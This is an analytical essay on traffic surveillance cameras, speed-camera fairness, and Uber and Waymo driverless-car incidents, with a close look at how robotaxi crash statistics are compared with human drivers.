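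A federal judge in Oklahoma later ruled against a sheriff's deputy who had looked up a car because it had California plates, and excluded the evidence from the search. According to Hindustan Times' *Flock cameras and the Fourth Amendment*, the deputy found more than 50 sightings of the car in several states over about a month, and only afterwards saw the driver commit a traffic offence. Flock expects an appeal, and the decision does not bind other courts.

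The car contained 91 pounds of methamphetamine, according to TechRadar's *Flock’s network is a form of ‘indiscriminate mass surveillance,’ judge rules*. The find makes the deputy's method look more reliable than it may be. When a search like this leads to an innocent driver, there is no evidence to challenge in court, so the public rarely hears about it. TechRadar cites an estimate of more than 100,000 warrantless searches a month.

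State courts were divided too. A California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's network of more than 500 cameras, following an earlier ruling that drivers can't expect privacy on public streets. In November, a Colorado judge allowed a lawsuit against Boulder's police to go ahead because the system, as the plaintiffs described it, could produce a detailed record of a person's movements. Denver7's *Boulder County judge lets lawsuit over Boulder’s Flock cameras move forward* reports that the records include one plaintiff's journeys to an Islamic centre and to protests. The judge hasn't decided whether the system is lawful.

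These rulings conflict less than they seem, because the systems differed in how much they could reveal. One photograph on a public road shows little about a driver, but a month of photographs can reveal her religion or politics. City councils can reduce this privacy risk without waiting for the courts. San Jose cut the storage period from a year to 30 days in March, and in April its police fired an officer for allegedly sharing location data with his cousin, according to myMotherLode's *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*.

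Other authorities have given up the cameras. Mountain View, also in California, ended its contract after its police found that Flock had given the federal government access to the city's data without permission. Flock says it doesn't share data with federal authorities. The company also argues, in KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*, that cities that remove the cameras lose a tool for solving violent crimes and finding missing people. That loss is real, but requiring a warrant to search past movements would still let police receive alerts about stolen cars.

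### Chicago's speed cameras

Chicago uses speed cameras to accuse people of a specific offence, and the tickets it sends are usually correct. State law requires staff to review every image before the city sends a ticket. In 2019 they confirmed an offence in only 28% of the cases that triggered a speed camera, so most unfounded cases never led to a ticket.

*Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022), a study for the city, compared crashes at 101 camera locations in 2010–2012, before the cameras were installed, with crashes in 2015–2017. Cities tend to install cameras after a few unusually bad years, and crashes often fall again anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The study therefore used similar streets without cameras to estimate how many crashes would have happened if the cameras had not been installed.

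| Worst injury in the crash | Simple comparison | Estimated effect of the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal or incapacitating | 1 fewer | 36 fewer |
| Other evident injury | 89 fewer | 68 fewer |
| Reported or claimed injury | 128 fewer | 100 fewer |
| Total | 218 fewer | 204 fewer |

The cameras prevented an estimated 12% of injury crashes and about 15% of the most serious ones. The second figure depends heavily on the model's prediction that serious crashes would have become more common without cameras. Studies elsewhere have also generally found fewer injuries with cameras, which makes the result more credible.

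ProPublica's *Chicago's "Race-Neutral" Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* (2022) found that between 2015 and 2019, households in mostly Black or Hispanic ZIP codes were about twice as likely to be ticketed as households in white ones. It also reported that the city had spread its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods. After allowing for features of the road, Sutton and Tilahun found no significant difference between majority Black and majority white areas in the share of passing vehicles that a camera ticketed. They found the gap when they grouped the tickets by where the drivers lived.

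Some residents may get more tickets partly because they drive more. Areas with fewer large grocery shops nearby had more tickets per household, perhaps because people there had to travel further for food. Road design also matters. ProPublica pointed to wider streets, which encourage speeding, in areas with more Black and Latino residents. Red-light cameras within 350 feet of a motorway made up 12.8% of the total but accounted for 32% of red-light tickets. Their share of cameras was about twice as high in majority Black areas as in majority white ones.

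Police officers might enforce traffic law less fairly than cameras do. Ionescu (2024), in *Study*, describes research which found that speed cameras ticketed Black and white drivers roughly in line with their share of road users, unlike police stops. A camera also can't turn a traffic offence into an armed confrontation. Removing the cameras could therefore increase the unfairness that their opponents want to end, and lead to more crashes.

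The size of the fine is easier to fix. A driver going 11 mph over the limit owes $100, which is a quarter of a week's income for someone who earns $400 a week and a twentieth for someone who earns $2,000. The penalty can double if the driver pays late. Residents of low-income areas incurred late fees on 46% of their tickets, compared with 17% in upper-income areas. Sutton and Tilahun recommended ending the doubling and setting fines that take account of the danger and the driver's ability to pay. Streetsblog Chicago's *UIC study* (2022) reported that the city would give low-income residents a 50% discount.

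The city could also reconsider individual cameras. A camera's effect on safety had little to do with how many tickets it issued, according to CBS News' *UIC Study Shows Little Relationship Between Chicago Speed Cameras' Safety Impact*. Where a camera issues thousands of tickets and crashes hardly fall, many drivers pay fines for little gain in safety. Sutton and Tilahun suggest slowing traffic in other ways on roads whose layout encourages speeding. Narrower lanes and speed humps slow drivers of all incomes without fining them.

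## What have driverless cars got wrong on public roads?

Nobody checks a driverless car's decision before the car acts on it, whereas staff in Chicago check every speed-camera image before the city sends a ticket. Someone on board or in a remote office can sometimes step in. A bad decision can start with software that fails to recognise something, predicts its movement wrongly or gives one aim too much priority over another, or with the people whose job is to help. Official documents on four American cases, one involving Uber and three involving Waymo, contain enough detail to separate these faults, at least partly.

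### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, worked out what happened from the car's records. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives a timeline of how the software classified Herzberg and the path it predicted for her.

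| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between staying still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
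| 2.5 | bicycle | rides along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | moves into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB explains that Uber's design did not account for people who cross the road away from a crossing.

The software predicted an object's path using its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in the next lane, for example, had the goal of driving along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions. Each change therefore erased the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road.

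At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres away and travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph). To stop in that distance, it needed a steady deceleration of only:

20² ÷ (2 × 74) = 2.7 m/s²

In the pedestrian collisions that Knight and colleagues studied, London bus drivers braked slightly harder than this on average. The car could have stopped without an emergency if its prediction had been correct.

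The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back the brakes for one second whenever a situation required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told the NTSB it worried that false activations would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

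The one-second delay probably mattered less than the limit on how quickly the brakes could build up. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, starting at 19.3 m/s. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the beginning, its speed at impact would have been:

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 8.0 m/s, or 18 mph

But if deceleration can increase by only 5 m/s² each second, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Under that limit, a car that started braking at once would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber would have had to remove both the delay and the limit to make a large difference so late.

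Uber had reason to worry about false activations, which caused most of the added danger in the London bus research. Its solution protected people in and behind the car from needless braking, but the software gave almost no protection to anyone it recognised late. The operator was supposed to make up for this, but the software did not alert her when the one-second delay began, 1.2 seconds before the crash. Drivers normally need about that long to react, so even an attentive operator who first noticed the danger then might have been too late.

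This operator was not watching the road. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, though she told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB found that Uber had cameras to monitor its operators but rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, while its rival Cruise used two.

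The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result.

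The crash began with poor recognition, which caused wrong predictions. Uber's priorities in an emergency and its weak supervision of operators then removed most of the chances to prevent the crash or make it less severe. Uber changed all of this after the crash. Its new software kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and braked as hard as it was allowed to even if that could only reduce the speed of a collision. Uber also put a second operator back in the cars. It told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

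Herzberg was crossing where signs prohibited it, but the central reservation had a brick path that looked like a place to cross. The city later replaced the path with rocks. *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2020) objects to making pedestrians mainly responsible for their own safety around automated cars. People in every city cross roads away from marked crossings, legally or not, so a system that can't predict this is not ready for city streets.

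### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When an American school bus stops, flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers usually have to stop because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. The next month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

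The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six cases since May of Waymo's driverless cars passing stopped school buses. Austin's school district had recorded 19 since the start of the school year. In one Austin case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

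In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. A recall is a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect, and for driving software it usually means an update. Waymo explained the fault in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. A car would stop correctly for a school bus, but its software might then calculate that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

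According to the filing, the existing rule about obstruction caused this problem only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo distributed the release widely in mid-September. The fault therefore lay in the ranking of two rules, but a change in prediction exposed it. A car should keep out of a bus's way in most traffic, and engineers might test that rule for years without noticing that it could override the duty to wait for children. In a rulebook like the ones Censi and colleagues describe, engineers could fix this by ranking waiting when a school bus signals above clearing its path.

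The software that Waymo blamed may not explain every violation. The Atlanta schools' count of violations goes back to May, but the software did not reach the cars until August at the earliest.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault and no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the San Antonio station KSAT that the cars now performed "better than human drivers in this important area". KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm.

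The safety researcher Philip Koopman writes that Waymo refused to stop operating. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he asks what evidence should make a company stop when its cars are known to be breaking a traffic law. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead. They could have prevented violations while the company tested its update, without taking a useful service away from people at busy times.

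Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, described the September incident as an "edge case", an engineering term for an unusual situation. The combination of a software change and an old rule may have been unusual, but school buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, usually at the times when Austin wanted the cars off the road.

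### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The update did not end the violations. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo met a school bus picking up children on a wide street in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

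The car then contacted remote assistance, whose staff answer queries from driverless vehicles but usually don't steer them. When asked whether this was a school bus with active signals, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

Here the car's first action was right, and the direct fault was in the human support. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer or why the software needed human help, so a weakness in the software's recognition may also have contributed.

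The design also relied heavily on a single answer. If an agent wrongly says that the signals are not active, the car may drive towards a child, whereas the opposite mistake only makes a car with no passengers wait a little longer. Waymo could guard against the more dangerous mistake by requiring a second agent to confirm a "No", or by keeping the car stationary while its own cameras still showed flashing lights or an extended arm. Either precaution would sometimes delay traffic, but rarely for longer than it takes a few children to board.

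Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo did. This gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, who also break this law. But each of those drivers made a separate decision, whereas Waymo uses the same software and remote assistance procedure across its fleet.

Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In early November, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It noted that most of the incidents reported in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished updating the cars.

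Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but a car can pass a school bus without anyone issuing a citation, and schools close for much of the summer. Investigators also have to separate cars that still followed the old ranking from cars that went wrong for other reasons, such as the agent's answer in January. If most of the later cases had other causes, the update may have fixed the fault described in the filing without making the cars safe around school buses.

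### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, less than two weeks after the remote-assistance error in Austin, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was driving away empty. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite direction and hurried across the road behind a tall SUV. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

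Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference could have mattered for the girl.

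NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" near a school during drop-off. Other children, a crossing guard and, by NHTSA's account, several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, so the car was well within it. But it was only about 12 metres past the end of a zone with a limit of 15 mph. Waymo's own figures show how much that small difference in speed could have mattered. When two cars brake equally hard over the same distance, the square of each car's speed falls by the same amount. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so in mph the fall was:

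17² − 6² = 253

A car that started at 15 mph has a squared speed of only 225, so it would have stopped before reaching her. Waymo's hypothetical attentive driver, starting at the same speed, would have hit her at about 11 mph. The calculation assumes that the girl moved the same way and that braking began at the same place. The margin is narrow, because a car starting at 16 mph would just have touched her. But driving the next 100 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 would have added less than two seconds to the journey.

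Waymo's comparison therefore covers reaction time but not the choice of speed. An attentive parent who had just passed a school entrance might have driven slower or faster than 17 mph. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Waymo thinks the vehicle behaved as expected. If it did, investigators need to know whether Waymo should have expected it to drive more slowly.

Nothing suggests that the car was slow to detect the girl once she was visible, so any fault must lie in its prediction or priorities. A planner that assigns risk only to road users it has already detected, like the Munich planner, will treat a gap between two stopped cars as empty. A more cautious planner would allow for a child in the gap, particularly outside a school at half past eight in the morning. Its designers would then have to decide how many seconds of delay to accept to protect a child who might not be there,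 which is the same problem Himmelreich describes at pedestrian crossings.

### Freeway road works

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, acknowledged that collisions there would be more severe and that construction work could differ from that on city streets.

In Phoenix, a Waymo drove past signs closing a slip road and entered planned road works on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it introduced better warnings about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

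Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it. He thought he and his fiancée were going to die. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential area.

Waymo suspended freeway rides and decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible reasons for the May incidents: the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or it had not recognised the road works. Waymo did not identify the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars had each fault.

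An invented case shows how the ranking could go wrong. A car is driving beside a lane closed off by cones when a lorry ahead brakes sharply. If the car brakes hard, the driver behind may hit it, but the closed lane looks empty. The planner calculates a small risk for braking and almost none for moving between the cones, so it steers the car into the closed lane.

The mistake is to treat a coned-off lane as safe because nobody is visible in it. Workers may be standing behind a machine, or the road surface may be missing further on. At 65 mph, a car needs more than 50 metres to stop, even when it brakes hard. Entering the lane moves risk from people in vehicles to people working on foot, so it is a moral decision even if the engineers thought of the cones only as obstacles.

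If the software ranked road works above every other hazard, a car could have a serious crash that it could have avoided by moving safely just inside the cones. The software needs a strong presumption against entering road works, but it also needs some estimate of the hidden danger there.

Software must also recognise road works before a ranking of hazards can help. Waymo's update improved recognition, gave road works more priority over other hazards and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote assistance more ability to help a car that had driven into one. The company told NHTSA that all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June and that freeway operations had begun to resume on 25 June. Press reports, including Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, date the return to July.

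The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

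On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, including for tests. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports the department's view that an incident in Burlingame happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Before the cars can return to the freeways, Waymo must show that they can detect road works and emergency vehicles and respond safely to them.

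Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, although California's order did not apply there. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company would continue testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. The ban was still in force on 18 November.

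Waymo's reply is accurate, but the absence of injuries is weak evidence that driving through road works is safe. Thirteen entries in April and May and three more in November are too few to show how often such an entry would kill a worker. The public accounts also do not establish whether the November cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and gave priority to something else. The two faults need different corrections, and Waymo had already tried to correct both.

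### No choice between lives

None of the four cases required a car to choose whose life to save. The Moral Machine's dilemmas always began with failed brakes, but nobody reported a brake failure in any of these cases. The freeway incidents come closest to such a choice, because the software may have been avoiding another hazard when the car entered the road works, but the filing does not suggest that a car had to hit either a worker or another driver.

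A car programmed with a perfect answer to the trolley problem could still have made all of these mistakes. Borenstein and colleagues warn that the problem may draw attention away from the wider system around a car, which in these cases included Uber's lone operator, the agent in Michigan, and the rules engineers wrote for stopping, waiting and slowing down.

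## How can anyone tell whether a deployed system decides well?

Investigators can explain why one car drove past a school bus, but a handful of cases can't show whether a fleet drives better or worse than people. To find out, researchers usually compare crashes per million miles. But deaths are rare, and a car can make many bad decisions without hitting anyone, so researchers also test how systems behave in chosen situations.

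### Counting the same crashes on both sides

American robotaxi operators must report their cars' crashes to NHTSA, and until June 2025 they had to report any physical contact. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed the speed of those involved by less than 1 mph. Human drivers usually tell the police about a crash only if somebody is hurt or the damage is expensive. According to NHTSA, about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. Comparing raw crash counts would therefore make robotaxis look far more dangerous than they are.

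One solution is to scale up the human figures:

estimated human rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share of crashes that go unreported)

Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, after correcting for crashes missing from police records. That implies about 2.56 recorded crashes per million miles (2.56 ÷ 0.68 = 3.77). Waymo's own cars have 0.67, so the correction raises the estimated reduction from 74% to 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national figure for unreported crashes may not fit every city. It does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

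Crash rates for human drivers and robotaxis must also use the same unit. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse, but its rate looks twice as high if we count crashes for humans and crashed vehicles for robotaxis. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both. It also leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

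### Waymo's figures and an outside check

The latest peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Waymo announced in *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* had accepted it. The table shows its results, with 95% confidence intervals, beside the company's newest figures, which run to June 2026.

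| Worst outcome of the crash | 127 million miles, adjusted for place and time | 271.3 million miles, adjusted for place |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer (77 to 88%) | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% fewer (80 to 93%) | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 90% fewer (78 to 100%) | 95% fewer |

The time of day matters because human drivers crash two to six times as often per mile between midnight and 4 am as they do on average. Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving at night and in dense areas. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that people who drove in the same places and at the same times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 69% to 75%.

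The newest figure for serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. A fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance could have had three by chance. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right.

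*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. The researchers read operators' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 crashes. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them for 68% of the "yes" cases and 16% of the "no" cases.

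Sixty-four of the 159 crashes involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% below the human rate (interval 60% to 75%), and their injury crash rate was 81% lower. IIHS did its own analysis but had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Waymo's website also quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles (the mileage is from Collision Repair Mag).

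In San Francisco, too, the comparison depends heavily on the crash rate used for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues put that rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave most weight to its busiest streets. Waymo's present rate in the city is 90% below its own benchmark but would be only 47% below the IIHS one. The second comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that nobody would report to the police. When Teoh and colleagues applied their own test to both Waymo and human drivers, they found that Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

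### New cars and empty cars

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They attribute much of the benefit to automatic emergency braking, which any new car can have.

Emergency braking can't explain most of the difference between Waymo's cars and human-driven ones. Waymo says that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and that these are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with claims against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars,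 and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall.

A stronger objection is that robotaxis often carry no one who could be hurt. About half of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS study were empty. The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates how much this matters, using fairly severe crashes of driverless cars from all American operators. Someone was hurt in 28.1% of these crashes, compared with 65.6% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 43.8%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone.

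Jang compares the severity of crashes, not their frequency, so the result doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. An empty car also benefits the person who would otherwise have been driving it, unless it adds traffic.

### Companies that publish no mileage

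Tesla and Zoox also claim their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Outsiders can't check this from crash reports alone. Teoh and colleagues found ten Zoox crashes that people might have reported to the police, but they couldn't tell whether ten was a lot without knowing the company's mileage. Federal law does not require operators to publish their mileage, and the IIHS study found that companies other than Waymo released little or none. The American reports also don't cover robotaxis in China.

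Jang works around the missing mileage data by comparing the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. In a rear-end collision between two human drivers, one car hits and the other is hit, so the two roles are equally common. Driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only about 0.12 times for every time they were hit from behind. Without the largest operator, the ratio was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45, which suggests that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead. The ratio can't show that driverless cars crash less often, and a car that brakes too abruptly would have a low ratio because other cars would hit it more often.

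The analysis also relies on a language model to sort crashes from the operators' descriptions. When Jang changed the text in ways that should not have mattered, the model's classification of whether people would report the crash changed in about 18% of cases. The result for rear-end crashes is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses the structured fields of the federal form.

### How many miles without a death?

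Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one and still be dangerous. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the distances in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is:

P = e^(−r × n)

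To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the human one, the fleet must drive so far that a worse fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of avoiding a death:

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

A single death raises the required distance from 275 million to 435 million miles. Even a fleet whose true death rate was half that of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

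The national rate also includes motorways and country roads. On the city roads in the IIHS study, the rate for human drivers was about 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting vehicles involved in fatal crashes rather than people killed. The higher the human rate, the fewer miles a fleet must drive before anyone can tell whether it matches that rate.

| Deaths or fatal crashes in the fleet's record | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to match 2.2 per 100 million |
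|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and covers at least two million more each week, so it has now passed 275 million. The distance it needs depends on the number of deaths. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, counts two deaths in all the crashes that companies had reported since 2021, but does not name the companies. If both deaths involved Waymo, it would need about 578 million miles to show that it matches the national rate. The test also ignores fault, so a death counts even if a speeding driver hit a stationary robotaxi. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths, and no other company has published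 a distance close to Waymo's.

The calculation also assumes that the fleet drives the same way throughout. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because the figures for each version would be too small to be useful. But one update can introduce a fault, as the school-bus recall showed, and hundreds of millions of safe miles with older software can't rule this out.

### What an average hides

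Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected at the rate for human drivers. If the cars had also injured ten children beside school buses, the reduction would have been 81%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

Separate figures for each group of road users help if there are enough crashes to count. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes between Waymos and cyclists that people would have reported, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers. The interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so cyclists might have faced much less danger from Waymos than from human drivers, or much more. Waymo's newer data cover over five times the distance and show nine injury crashes with cyclists, where 65 were expected, and seven with pedestrians, where 93 were expected.

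These are good results for people outside the car, but Waymo doesn't report them separately for children or road workers. Its figures also leave out freeways, where its cars drove into construction zones. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate was falling, but California banned the cars from freeways. A falling crash rate doesn't rule out dangerous driving, because a driver who speeds past road workers every week may go years without hitting one.

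Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human drivers' crashes don't count vehicles that weren't touched. But if a robotaxi pulled out and a cyclist fell while swerving to avoid it, the injury would not appear in the comparison. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, says a company's overall figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams.

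California's rules of April 2026 will provide some of the missing information. Companies must report their total mileage, every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, and whether the stuck car blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also report hard braking, which can reveal false activations and near misses. The braking requirement applies only to cars with a testing permit on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, so it excludes robotaxis in commercial service and most streets around schools.

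### Deploy now or wait?

If driverless cars are already somewhat safer than people, every year of delay means more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much better ones, and found that early release would prevent more harm.

The case for releasing driverless cars early depends partly on the risk of a backlash, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 people a year die in the traffic that driverless cars could replace. Today's cars would prevent 10 of those deaths a year, and the cars available in five years would prevent 50. Waiting five years would therefore mean 50 more deaths. But if a terrible early crash led to a ban that delayed the better cars by three years, 150 more people would die. Early release is then the better choice only if the chance of such a ban is below one in three. The risk is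 real. Teoh and colleagues note that a single crash was enough to shut down each of the driverless programmes at Uber and Cruise.

The moral objection is that the people who bear the risk may not be those who gain. Suppose that 70 of the 100 deaths are people in vehicles and 30 are pedestrians. New cars might reduce deaths in vehicles to 45 and raise pedestrian deaths to 45. Ten fewer people would die each year, even though 15 more pedestrians would be killed.

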